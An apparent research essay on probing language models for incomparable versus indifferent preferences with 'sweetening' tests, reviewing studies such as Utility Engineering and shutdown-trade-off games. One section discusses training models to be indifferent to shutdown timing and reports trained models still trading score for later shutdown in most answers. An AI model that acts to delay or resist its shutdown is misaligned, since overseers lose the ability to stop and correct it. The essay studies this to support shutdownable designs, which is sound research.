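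Refusals need their own category, as in a forced-choice study. A reply such as "As an AI, I don't have preferences" applies equally to every pair, so it gives no information about any particular pair. Counting it as "equal" or "can't rank" would falsely record indifference or incomparability.

### Asking for a set of acceptable options

A model that has learned not to state preferences may still say which options it would accept. The researcher can show it a list and ask for every acceptable option, without asking it to rank them.

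Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, use sets of this kind for a car assistant that has to decide which objects are relevant to a trip. A driver going out in the rain might be equally happy with an umbrella or a raincoat, so the assistant should be able to select both. They ask the language model about pairs of objects, allow "none" as an answer, and compute the sets from its answers. They assume complete preferences, so they interpret "none" as indifference. If the model picks a different object when the order of the two changes, they count that as indifference too.

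The number of ties then depends on how they are calculated. One method puts all objects that form a cycle into the same group of equals. The other gives each object one point for every object it beats and half a point for every tie, and separates any two objects with different totals. With GPT-4, and slightly different prompts, the first method sorted 40 objects into about 2 groups and the second into more than 24. The imagined driver's preferences had between 3 and 4 groups on average. The first method's result is the spread of indifference that Donald Davidson and Marschak warned about.

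Asking for the set directly avoids this problem, but the wording matters. "Acceptable" can mean "good enough", so a model might accept a horse while preferring a kayak. A better instruction tells the model to leave out any option if it would rather have another on the list. The list should also include something clearly bad, such as a broken bicycle. If the model keeps the bicycle, it is probably accepting everything by default. If it drops the bicycle and keeps the kayak and the horse, it has at least compared the options.

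Keeping both options is consistent with either indifference or incomparability. Telling the two apart requires a longer list of options, as in Gerasimou's experiment with gift cards.

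## Running a sweetening probe on a language model

A neutral answer is informative only if the model uses the label as the researcher intended. A sweetening probe avoids labels by applying the small-improvement test to forced choices. A search found no published work that applies this test directly to a language model. An example in *Utility Engineering* comes close, but its steps are too large to distinguish indifference from incomparability.

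### GPT-4o, $3,000 and a car

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it preferred a car or a sum of money, using three different sums and presenting the options in both orders. They use this example to support their view that a model expresses indifference by choosing the same letter in both orders.

| Sum of money | Answer when the money is A | Answer when the car is A | GPT-4o picks |
|---|---|---|---|
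| $1,000 | B | A | the car in both orders |
| $3,000 | A | A | whichever comes first |
| $10,000 | A | B | the money in both orders |

They conclude that GPT-4o has meaningful preferences between money and cars, and that answering "A" both times reflects "a lack of strong opinion on intermediate trade-offs". The answers at $1,000 and $10,000 support the first conclusion, because a model that ignored the content of the options wouldn't switch from the car to the money as the sum grew. But the model presumably prefers more money to less, so at most one sum can be exactly as good as the car, and having no strong opinion across a range of sums is therefore not the same as indifference.

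The results for the three sums fit a tie at $3,000 and a gap between $2,000 and $6,000, where GPT-4o can't rank the car against the money, equally well. In both cases it would take the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. The gap could be anywhere from zero to almost $9,000 wide.

The two explanations predict different answers at $3,100. If GPT-4o values the car exactly as much as $3,000, and prefers $3,100 to $3,000, it should pick $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it has a gap, it may well keep answering "A".

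There is already some reason to doubt an exact tie, since it would be a coincidence if the one tied sum were a round $3,000. That sum would be much more likely to fall within an unsettled range several hundred dollars wide. But the researchers may have tried other sums first, and a bias towards the first option would also create an unsettled range, even if the preferences had no gap.

### The steps of the probe

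The full procedure has six steps. A and B are the original options, and A+ and B+ are their improved versions.

1. Find a pair, A and B, that is unsettled when the model sees it in both orders.
2. Choose a sweetener, which is a small improvement that can grow in steps, and use it to write A+ and B+.
3. Confirm that the model reliably picks A+ over A and B+ over B, in both orders.
4. Ask the model to choose between A+ and B, and between B+ and A, again in both orders.
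5. Increase the sweetener and repeat steps 3 and 4, until A+ beats B and B+ beats A in both orders.
6. Report how wide the range was over which the pair stayed unsettled.

The researcher should decide in advance what counts as settled. A reasonable rule is that the model must pick the same option in at least 90% of its answers in each order, with enough answers to tell 90% from a weaker preference. The researcher should also collect fresh answers for the pair in step 1 before starting the probe, because a pair chosen for its nearly even split in old data may have split that way by chance, and the model may have a clear preference.

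The researcher should ask each question in a new conversation. In a shared conversation, a model that has just chosen the car over $3,000 might answer the $3,100 question to be consistent with that choice, or might infer what the researcher is testing. The researcher should also keep the wording the same throughout, including any instruction to reason before answering. To test whether reflection closes a gap, it is better to run the whole probe twice, once with reasoning and once without.

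### Choosing the sweetener

Money is convenient because it comes in any amount and the model almost certainly prefers more of it. Other scales are less reliable. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling et al., 2024) described intensities of pain and pleasure with phrases running from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Some models treated "extremely mild" as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely". A researcher who softened a pain from "mild" to "extremely mild" might therefore have made the option less attractive to the model, a mistake that Step 3 would catch.

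The same problem arises when the model has to carry out the task it chooses. Wang and colleagues had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of one task, such as sorting 5 or 10 words, and then do the work. They repeatedly doubled both lengths, up to 80 and 160 items, and ran 30 trials for each pair. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting Roman numerals, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In models that reason before answering, part of the difference came from choosing the longer version of creative tasks.

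A shorter list to sort may thus sweeten the task for one model, while a shorter list of metaphors may make the task less attractive to another. The trials by Wang and colleagues are in effect step 3 of the probe, because they compare two versions of the same task. The probe also requires a comparison they lack, between the shortened sorting task and a different task that the model neither clearly prefers nor clearly rejects.

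A car is harder to sweeten than a sum of money, because adding $100 to the car turns one option into a bundle. Hosseini and colleagues found that models usually judge which of two bundles another person prefers by comparing the best item in each. If a model compared its own options this way, it might count the $100 when choosing between two identical cars but ignore it when choosing between a car and $3,000. The second pair would then look insensitive to sweetening only because the model ignored the sweetener. A second probe can improve the car itself, for instance by lowering its mileage. If neither change produces a preference, the bundle is unlikely to be the reason.

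The first sweetener should be the smallest that the model reliably prefers in step 3, because a large one could hide a narrow gap.

### Why both options need a sweetener

A model may slightly prefer one option in an unsettled pair. Suppose GPT-4o values the car at $3,080, but its answers are too irregular to show this. Raising the money from $3,000 to $3,050 still leaves the car slightly ahead. A researcher who sweetened only the money would see the larger sum fail to beat the car and might report a gap. Adding the $50 to the car instead would increase its lead to the equivalent of $130.

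Testing both sides works whichever way the model leans. If its ranking is complete, then A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

- If A ≽ B, then A+ ≻ A ≽ B, so A+ ≻ B.
- If B ≽ A, then B+ ≻ B ≽ A, so B+ ≻ A.

A model with complete and transitive preferences must therefore prefer at least one of the sweetened options to its unsweetened rival. This holds whether the model is indifferent between A and B or slightly prefers one of them, so the researcher doesn't have to show that it valued them exactly equally.

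| A+ against B | B+ against A | Interpretation, leaving noise aside |
|---|---|---|
| A+ wins | B+ wins | a tie, or a lean or gap smaller than the sweetener |
| unsettled | B+ wins | a lean towards B, or a gap with A near its lower end |
| A+ wins | unsettled | a lean towards A, or a gap with B near its lower end |
| unsettled | unsettled | a gap at least as wide as the sweetener on both sides |

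Answers from a real model are noisy, so judging whether a preference is "unsettled" requires a baseline, which step 3 provides. If the model picks $3,100 over $3,000 in 97% of its answers, and values the car exactly as much as $3,000, then a random utility model with the same noise for every option predicts that it will also pick $3,100 over the car 97% of the time. Extra noise in judging cars could explain a modest shortfall, such as a rate of 90%, but there would have to be a great deal of it to explain a rate that stays at 50%.

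### A finer grid for the car

The next table shows invented results of the probe for two imaginary models. Both models answer "A" when they have no preference, and both would produce the published pattern at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000. One values the car exactly as much as $3,000, and the other has a gap. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that pick the sweetened option, first when it is option A and then when it is option B.

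| Sweetener | Tie: more money against the car | Tie: car plus cash against $3,000 | Gap: more money against the car | Gap: car plus cash against $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98 / 3 | 97 / 2 | 98 / 3 | 97 / 2 |
| $100 | 99 / 97 | 98 / 96 | 98 / 4 | 98 / 2 |
| $500 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 | 99 / 5 | 98 / 6 |
| $1,000 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 99 / 9 | 99 / 94 |
| $2,000 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 99 |
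| $7,000 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

For the model with a tie, adding $100 to either option is enough to make the model choose it in both orders. The model with a gap still picks whichever option comes first when the money rises to $4,000, and it takes the money in both orders only at $5,000. It takes the car in both orders when $1,000 is added to the car, but not when $500 is.

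The money can rise by at least $1,000 without settling the pair, but not by $2,000. The car can gain at least $500, but not $1,000. Adding the two sides gives an unsettled range between $1,500 and $3,000 wide, provided that adding $500 to the car has the same effect as taking $500 off the money. The researcher can check this assumption by offering the plain car against $2,500. For the model with a tie, the same calculation gives a width of less than $200.

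The grid also shows why the two orders should stay separate. If the researcher varies only the money, the model with a gap has two switching points. It starts to take the money between $2,000 and $2,500 when the money is listed first, and between $4,000 and $5,000 when it is listed second. The distance between these points is the width of the range. Pooling the orders would obscure this distance by producing shares of about 50%.

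A position bias would also separate the two switching points, so a range like this is a reason to run further controls before calling it a gap.

A good report gives the last unsettled and the first settled step on each side, because the true edge lies between them. It also gives the smallest sweetener that passed step 3, because a range of $1,500 means more when a $10 difference is enough to change the model's choices than when it takes $1,000. For money, it helps to give the width of the range as a proportion of the original amount too, such as half for a width of $1,500 and an original $3,000.

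Some ranges have no upper limit. The student who ranks careers only when income and interest agree will never prefer law to philosophy because of a higher salary, however large, since philosophy stays more interesting. Making the legal career more interesting could still settle the choice, so the width of a range depends on the sweetener as well as the pair. A researcher should set the largest sweetener in advance and report a range that extends past it as "at least" that wide. A researcher who tries only one kind of improvement should also name it.

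### Looking for triples in existing data

Researchers who already have many pairwise choices can search them for sweetening tests that nobody planned. They need three options x, y and z for which

- x against y is unsettled,
- y against z is unsettled, and
- x against z is decisive.

Exact indifference rules out this pattern because if x ~ y and y ~ z, transitivity gives x ~ z, so the model should have no clear choice between x and z. In the sweetening test, x is A+, y is B and z is A. The model in the table that has a gap produces such a triple with $3,500, the car and $3,000. In a triple search, x and z can be unrelated outcomes, so x doesn't have to be an improved version of z.

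"Unsettled" has to be defined strictly. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of the two small steps sum to the log-odds of the large one, so two slight preferences in the same direction can add up to a clear one.

| x over y and y over z | x over z, according to Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| 55% each | 60% |
| 60% each | 69% |
| 70% each | 84% |

A search that used the 70% limit for low confidence from *Utility Engineering* would therefore find "decisive" pairs at 84% that can be explained without a gap. A triple at 52%, 53% and 98% is much harder to explain without one, though an unusually noisy y could still produce it.

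The data from *Utility Engineering* are poorly suited to this search. Its standard procedure covers 7% of the possible pairs. If the procedure chose pairs at random, only about one triple in 2,700 would have all three comparisons, or roughly 7,700 of the 20.7 million possible triples. Instead, it is more likely to choose pairs with similar fitted utilities. This raises the number of complete triples, but mostly adds ones in which x and z are also close, whereas the search needs x and z to be far apart. Any pseudolabels must also be removed before the search, because they follow transitivity automatically.

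Chawla and colleagues collected much more suitable data. Because they asked about every pair, each set of 50 items has 19,600 complete triples. Their own test looks for a different failure of transitivity. It orders three items from most to least chosen and calculates

max( max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0 ),

where p_ij is the share of answers that pick i over j. The result is positive when the model is *less* decisive about the two outer items than about one of the neighbouring pairs. In a triple that suggests a gap, the model is far more decisive about the outer items. With shares of 50%, 50% and 98%, the formula gives max(0.50 − 0.98, 0) = 0. A model could have thousands of such triples without adding anything to this measure, so finding them requires a separate count.

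Two of the four sets have correct answers. In one, the models choose which of two American cities has more people, and in the other, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Missing knowledge can produce the same kind of triple here, because a model may have learned that one isotope far outlasts another but nothing about a third. The true order of half-lives has no gaps, so the isotope triples show how often missing knowledge alone creates the pattern. If the jokes and moral dilemmas produced no more of these triples than the isotopes did, the triples would be weak evidence for gaps in the model's values.

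With 19,600 triples, some will fit the pattern by chance. One remedy is to search half of the answers and check every hit in the other half. The middle option, y, is a good candidate for the full probe if it is unsettled against a long stretch of options that the model otherwise ranks clearly.

### Studies of graded trade-offs

The closest published experiments raise the stakes on one side of a choice step by step. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time. The penalty or reward has a rank from 0 to 10, and each model played 50 times at every rank.

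For each model and version, they fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers that picked 3:

log-odds of picking 3 = β₀ + β₁ · rank.

The curve crosses 50% at −β₀/β₁, which the paper calls the switching point. The rank had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and version, and 15 of those had a switching point within the scale. The paper classifies only 5 of the 48 as coherent trade-offs and finds no trade-off in 26.

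A year earlier, Keeling and colleagues had used the same game with stated pain and pleasure instead of penalties for an AI system. GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ gave up points for pleasure once the pleasure's numerical intensity passed a threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the points almost every time.

These experiments show that some models respond to fine gradations, which a sweetening probe needs. But a switching point, like the indifference point for delayed money in *Utility Engineering*, doesn't show how wide any unsettled range is, so the slope matters here too. A logistic curve falls from 90% to 10% over 4.39/|β₁| ranks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deletion, β₁ is −4.63, so the fall takes about one rank. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and restrictions on its capabilities, β₁ is −0.72, so it takes about six, from rank 2 to rank 8. Mikaelson and colleagues report a switching point of 5.15 for this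 case and count it as their only fully "adaptive" trade-off. Either a gap over those ranks or noise could produce this gradual fall.

A sharp switch doesn't rule out a gap either. A model might take the points whenever it can't rank them against the penalty. It would then switch abruptly at the far edge of the gap, and its choices wouldn't show where the gap began. Swapping the order of two options can expose such a default, as it does for the car. In this game the number 3 always brings the most points, so that check isn't available.

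Their classification would also mislabel a clean gap. A model might always pick 3 at low ranks, half the time at four middle ranks, and never at high ranks. With 50 answers per rank, the four middle shares would scatter around 50% and would rarely fall steadily from one rank to the next. Mikaelson and colleagues call a curve that goes up and down "unstable", and an unstable curve can count as a "weak" trade-off at best. They put 22 of the 48 combinations in the unstable class. Some of those may have a flat stretch in the middle, which the shares at each rank would show better than the label does.

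To turn the game into a sweetening probe, the researchers would have to ask the model directly whether it prefers a penalty of rank 4 to one of rank 5 (step 3). They would also have to sweeten the other side by raising the points for picking 3, for instance from 3 to 3.1.

### Models trained to have a gap

A probe that finds no gap may have missed one. Running it on a positive control, a model trained to have a gap, helps check for this. One candidate is the kind of agent that Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Developers would train it to have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same length of time. It would prefer good work to bad work within any given running time, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley argues that it would then not resist being shut down.

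Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents that collect coins in a small grid and can press a button to delay their shutdown. The agent goes through the same grid many times, and its reward shrinks for a running time that it has already chosen often. With two possible running times, the reward in round i is

λ^(N − (i−1)/2) · c/m.

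N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this running time, c is the value of the coins it collects, m is the most it could have collected in that time, and λ is 0.9. An agent that has chosen the long run in all of the first eight rounds gets 0.9⁴ = 0.66 times the usual reward if it chooses the long run again, and 0.9⁻⁴ = 1.52 times the usual reward if it chooses the short run. Because the agent can't tell the rounds apart, it does best by choosing at random between the two running times and collecting as much as possible in each.

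Dividing by m should make this a gap rather than a tie. If the best short run improves from 2 coins to 3, c and m rise together, so the agent still has no reason to choose the short run more often. But when it chooses between a short run with 2 coins and one with 3, it has reason to take the one with 3. If the two lengths were tied, the extra coin would make the agent choose the short run more often.

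Random choice alone would not distinguish incomparability from indifference. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. An agent that valued the two runs equally could also meet this definition of lacking a preference. One of their experiments resembles a sweetening probe, because it varies the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stays at 1, but they trained new agents for each value. When the reward was not divided by m, the agents still chose both running times fairly often whenever the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This shows which rewards produce random choice, not how one trained agent responds when an option improves.

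Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On 7 October 2026 they corrected their results in the online version, because order effects had partly caused the earlier ones. Although they were deliberately creating random choice, they had mistaken some order effects for it. They repeated the experiment with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason briefly before answering.

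The new prompts describe a task, such as analysing data for an economist, and let the model choose when it will be shut down and how good its work will be. In one prompt, the model can score 5 or 3 if shutdown comes after 50,000 steps, and 9 or 7 if it comes after 100,000. The researchers trained four open-weight models on 2,048 such prompts and tested the models on 500 prompts about other kinds of task. They measured how randomly a model chose between running times by entropy, which is 1 when it chooses both times equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one.

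| Measure on the test prompts | Ordinary training | Training for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness between running times | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.65 to 0.88 |
| Share of the best available score for the chosen time | at least 0.999 | 0.990 to 0.998 |

With only eight answers per prompt, a model that chose each option with equal probability would score about 0.90 on the first measure, so the best result is close to the maximum. The choices also remain random when the order of the options is fixed. The second measure already covers step 3, since these models almost always choose the better work for a given running time.

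A researcher could easily add the remaining steps to the prompt above by offering a score of 5 after 50,000 steps against 9 after 100,000, then raising the 5 to 6, 7 and 8. Next, they would return the first score to 5 and raise the 9 to 10. If training has created the intended gap, the model will keep choosing each running time some of the time. If the result is a tie instead, either the training produced something other than a gap or the probe is too insensitive to trust on GPT-4o.

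The model with ordinary training can serve as the opposite control. Its reward depended only on the score, so equal scores after 50,000 and 100,000 steps would have earned the same reward. Adding one point to either option should therefore settle the choice. The researcher first has to check that the model doesn't already favour one option when the scores are equal, because the later shutdown brings the higher score in the published examples and the model may have learned to favour later shutdown.

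The trained gap is less reliable on prompts unlike those used in training. Cullen and colleagues also let the models make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at either running time. An agent of the kind Thornley describes should refuse. Training for a gap made the models accept less often, but they still accepted in 66% to 93% of answers. The control should therefore use prompts close to the training prompts.

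These models also choose at random when they have no preference, while GPT-4o answered "A". A probe that works on them might therefore miss a gap that shows up as a fixed letter. A control that needs no training covers this case. The researcher describes the student's two careers in the prompt, scoring law 8 for income and 4 for interest, and philosophy 3 and 9, and gives the model a rule for choosing. Under the first rule, the model adds up each career's scores, picks the higher total, and answers "A" if the totals are equal. Under the second, it picks a career only if that career is at least as good on both scores and better on one, and otherwise answers "A". Both totals are 12, so the model answers "A" in both orders under either rule. If the income score for law is raised to 8.1, the model picks law in both orders under the first rule but still answers "A" under the second. Someone who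 doesn't know which rule is in the prompt should be able to identify it from the probe's results.

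## Ruling out noise, thresholds and shifting contexts

Suppose the car probe gives the results we would expect from a gap in the model's preferences. The model reliably picks $3,500 over $3,000, and the car plus $500 over the car alone. But it picks $3,500 over the car alone only about half the time, and it picks the car plus $500 over $3,000 only about half the time too. A model with complete preferences could still give these answers. The researcher may have asked too few times, the model may overlook small differences or be erratic about cars, or its ranking may change between conversations. A researcher can check most of these explanations, because each predicts results that a gap doesn't.

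### Too few answers

A share p estimated from n independent answers has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). For an even split of 20 answers, that is 22 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Detecting a slight preference takes far more answers than most studies collect. The number needed to tell a true rate of p from 50% is roughly

n = ( (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )².

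This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that four out of five such studies would detect the difference.

| True rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

The probe itself needs fewer answers than the table suggests. If the model picks $3,500 over $3,000 in 97% of its answers and is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should also pick $3,500 over the car about 97% of the time. The chance of a 10–10 split in 20 answers would then be less than one in ten billion. Sweetening both options has already ruled out a slight preference for either one.

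Noise is a bigger problem when the sweetener is weak. Suppose the model picks A+ over A only 60% of the time. It should then pick A+ over B 60% of the time if A and B are tied, and 50% of the time if they are incomparable. Telling these rates apart takes about 190 answers if the researcher knows the 60% exactly, and about 390 answers per question if the researcher has to estimate both rates. Using a sweetener strong enough that the model almost always picks A+ over A requires fewer answers.

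These figures assume independent answers. Regenwetter (2010) discusses when repeated choices by one person meet this condition, and suggests separating the repetitions with decoy questions so that memory doesn't link them. With a language model, starting a new conversation for each repetition serves the same purpose. But answers to one wording of a question only reveal the rate for that wording. If a researcher spreads 780 answers evenly over ten wordings, and differences between wordings account for 5% of the variance, the effective number of answers is 780/(1 + 77 · 0.05), or about 160. Adding wordings would increase this number more than adding repetitions.

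Researchers can sometimes avoid sampling with open-weight models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* takes choice probabilities directly from the logits, the model's internal scores for each possible next word, which gives an exact probability for a particular prompt. This works less well if the model reasons before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happens to write, which the researcher has to sample.

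### Differences too small to count

In 1956, Luce described a person who can't taste the difference between two cups of coffee when one contains an extra hundredth of a sugar cube. She has no preference between neighbouring cups in a long row, but a clear one between the two ends. Luce called this structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, every option has a value u, and the agent prefers x to y only if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold t:

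x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + t.

Luce treated pairs within the threshold as indifferent, which makes indifference intransitive. Under the stricter definition used here, these pairs count as gaps, but trivial ones, because the agent has a value for each option and just overlooks small differences.

An agent like this can fail a sweetening test. If it values the car at $3,000 and its threshold is $200, it won't prefer $3,100 to the car. It won't prefer $3,100 to $3,000 either, which is why the probe also compares A+ with A.

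That control isn't enough if the researcher sweetens only one option. Suppose the agent values the car at $3,150. It prefers $3,250 to $3,000, because the $250 difference exceeds the threshold, but it has no preference between $3,250 and the car. Sweetening the car as well exposes the threshold, because the car plus $250 is worth $3,400 to the agent, $400 more than the plain $3,000.

This holds for any agent with one fixed threshold t. Suppose that u(B) ≥ u(A) and that B+ has passed its control, so u(B+) > u(B) + t. Then u(B+) > u(A) + t, which means that B+ ≻ A. If u(A) is larger, the same reasoning gives A+ ≻ B. Such an agent must therefore prefer at least one sweetened option to its rival, so if a model prefers neither, a single fixed threshold can't explain its choices.

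### Similar options are easier to compare

The threshold may depend on which options are compared. Two sums of money differ in only one respect, so a model may detect a $10 difference between them but fail to detect a $500 difference in value between money and a car. Both controls would then succeed and both sweetenings would fail, even if the model assigned a definite value to every option.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces this problem to an example the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen published in 1958, and to a version credited to Savage. A child can't choose between a pony and a bicycle. The shopkeeper brings a second bicycle that is identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still hesitates. When a parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

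He and Natenzon study a model in which the probability of choosing i over j is

ρ(i, j) = F( (u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j) ).

Here u is the value of an option, and d is a distance that measures how different the two options are. F is an increasing function with F(0) = 0.5, such as the Φ of the Thurstonian model. Two bicycles are close together, so adding even a bell to one produces a decisive choice. A bicycle and a pony are far apart, so adding a bell has a negligible effect. The difference in distance can therefore explain the child's choices without a gap.

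The best evidence comes from a task in which no two options can be incomparable. In 1969, the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked inmates of a Michigan prison which of two rectangles had the larger area. Three of the rectangles appear in a paper by He and Natenzon. Two have equal areas but different shapes, and people chose each of them half of the time. The third is slightly larger than both. People correctly chose it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. Any two areas can be ranked, so the 18-point drop shows only that different shapes are harder to compare.

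Choices about money show a similar drop. In a 2012 experiment, Caltech students chose between a risky lottery and a safer one that the experimenters had adjusted until each student chose the two about equally often. When offered a third lottery that was better than the safer one in every way, students chose it over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time.

In both experiments, the improved option still won clearly more than half of the time. He and Natenzon prove that their formula fits a set of choice probabilities if and only if they are "moderately transitive". This means that if people choose i over j and j over k more than half of the time, they must choose i over k more often than the smaller of those two rates. In the probe, this condition requires the model to pick A+ over B more than 50% of the time if A and B are evenly matched. But the condition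 sets no minimum margin, and no finite number of answers can distinguish exactly 50% from very slightly above it.

The excess can be very small in Tversky's "elimination by aspects" model. The agent picks an attractive aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and drops any option that lacks it. Aspects that both options share can't decide the choice. Suppose trips to Paris and Rome each have aspects with a total weight of 10 that the other lacks, and a small cash bonus has a weight of 0.2. The agent always picks Paris with the bonus over Paris without it, but picks Paris with the bonus over Rome only 10.2/20.2, or 50.5%, of the time. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) counts this agent, and every other that fits He and Natenzon's formula, as maximally rational in choices between pairs. A failed sweetening is therefore not a sign of irrationality either.

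A hard comparison and a gap differ in how the answers change as the sweetener grows. The next table compares a Thurstonian version of the formula with a gap that ends $1,500 above the original sum. It assumes that the car and $3,000 are equally attractive on average, that each extra dollar adds the same value, and that adding $500 to the money raises its share to 55%.

| Money offered against the car | Hard comparison | Gap |
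|---|---|---|
| $3,500 | 55% | 50% |
| $4,000 | 60% | 50% |
| $5,000 | 69% | close to 100% |
| $8,000 | 90% | close to 100% |

A hard comparison gives a slow climb that starts immediately, while a gap gives a flat stretch and then a jump. Difficulty could also produce the flat stretch if each increase made the money harder to compare with the car. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes an assumption that limits this explanation. If difficulty behaves like a distance, two easy comparisons can't be linked by an arbitrarily hard one. Under this assumption, since $3,500 is easy to compare with $3,000, it can't be much harder to compare with the car than $3,000 was. "Weak utility" models drop the assumption, but they could explain the flat stretch only by adjusting the difficulty of every pair separately.

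Real gaps may have blurred edges, which would make the jump more gradual. A second check measures the difficulty directly. The researcher replaces the car with a basket of goods whose listed prices add up to $3,000, and asks whether that total is higher or lower than a sum of money. This question has a correct answer, as the rectangles did. If the model can spot a $100 difference, dissimilarity alone is a poor explanation for its failure to choose between $3,500 and the car. The check isn't perfect, because adding prices is easier than judging what a car is worth.

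### One erratic option

The formula for hard comparisons gives every pair its own difficulty, whereas the Thurstonian fit in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. The Thurstonian fit can therefore only explain a failed sweetening by giving one of the outcomes an extremely large variance, the size of which can be calculated.

Let A and A+ have a standard deviation of 1, and let the model pick A+ over A 99% of the time. Because Φ(2.33) = 0.99, their means must differ by 2.33 · √2 = 3.29. Let B have the same mean as A, and let the model pick A+ over B only 52% of the time. Because Φ(0.05) = 0.52, the standard deviation σ of B must satisfy

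3.29 / √(1 + σ²) = 0.05,

which gives σ ≈ 66.

With this much noise, the model's choices between B and nearly any other outcome would be erratic. For the model to pick an outcome over B 90% of the time, that outcome's mean would have to be about 84 units above B's, more than 25 times the distance between A and A+. Suppose A is $3,000, A+ is $3,500, B is the car, and value rises in proportion to money. The model should then pick $10,000 over the car only 76% of the time, and the car over $1,000 only 58% of the time. GPT-4o's published answers to these two questions were the same in both orders, which is hard to reconcile with so much noise.

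A gap belongs to a pair of options, so a gap between the car and money doesn't imply that answers about the car will be erratic in other comparisons. The researcher can compare the car with a motorcycle, a holiday and a laptop, and with better and worse versions of each, to see whether the answers change sharply as the other option improves. If they do, the car isn't erratic, and the problem is specific to comparing cars with money. If the answers are unsettled in every comparison, the car may be noisy, or it may be incomparable with many things. Sweetening the car, like the raise for the philosophical career earlier, helps to distinguish these two possibilities if each option's noise is independent.

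In more flexible models, related options can share noise. If the values of all options that include a car rise and fall together, the car plus $500 will beat the plain car every time, although choices between a car and anything else will remain erratic. Testing the car against a motorcycle or a laptop also checks for this kind of noise.

Models are sometimes erratic about a particular option. Chawla and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 14B which of two American cities has more people, and their method split its answers into several rankings of 50 cities. Denver, the 19th largest city in the country, came third in two of the rankings and 41st in the most common one. About 14% of the triples that included Denver broke the strong transitivity rule, compared with an average of 6%. An analysis of unsettled pairs should include a similar count for each option, because a few badly understood outcomes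 could account for a large share of those pairs.

### Rankings that change with the context

Suppose the model's ranking depends on running costs in half of its conversations, giving A+ ≻ A ≻ B, and on getting to work in the other half, giving B ≻ A+ ≻ A. The model has a complete ranking in every conversation, but if the researcher pools the answers, it chooses A+ over A every time and chooses each of them over B half of the time. A model with a gap would produce the same results if it picked at random. Sweetening B doesn't help tell the two cases apart, because the context still decides whether the money or the car ranks higher.

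There is a limit to what changing contexts can explain. In any context where A+ ≻ A and A ≻ B, the model must also rank A+ above B. Therefore

P(A+ over B) ≥ P(A+ over A) + P(A over B) − 1.

If changing contexts explain the answers, a model that picks A+ over A 98% of the time and A over B 50% of the time has to pick A+ over B at least 48% of the time. A result near 50% meets this minimum, so no number of pooled answers to these questions could rule out changing contexts.

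The underlying reason for the similarity is that the theories behind Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment also give an agent a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree, an idea that Cailloux and Destercke credit, for lotteries, to a 2004 paper by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. If the set contains one function for running costs and one for getting to work, both rank A+ above A, but they disagree about A+ and B. An agent that consults both functions at once cannot compare A+ and B, while an agent that draws one of them for each conversation has a strict preference every time.

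Whether the second agent's preferences are incomplete depends on what counts as a preference. Cailloux and Destercke require a preference to be stable under irrelevant changes of context, and by that standard the agent has none between the car and the money. A researcher interested in what the model will do in a single conversation should say instead that it has a preference that varies. The two descriptions lead to different expectations, because within a conversation the agent that draws one function will press consistently for the car or for the money, while the agent that consults both won't press for either.

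The context may shift even when the prompt is controlled. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test of transitivity separately for each wording and each order of presentation, and the violations remained significant for every combination of model and task. If a mixture of rankings causes the violations, as they suggest, the model can switch between rankings even when the prompt stays the same. They also note that their method can't separate a mixture from noise correlated across options, and that nobody has yet independently confirmed that the inferred rankings exist inside the models.

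### Asking everything in one conversation

To distinguish a gap from changing contexts, the researcher can ask the probe's questions in a single conversation and record the *combinations* of answers. The two most informative questions are the choice between A+ and B and the choice between B+ and A. The table shows how often each combination should occur for noise-free agents that always pick A+ over A and B+ over B.

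| A+ or B? | B+ or A? | Tie | Two contexts, equally common | Gap, picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | B+ | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| A+ | A | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| B | B+ | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| B | A | 0% | 0% | 25% |

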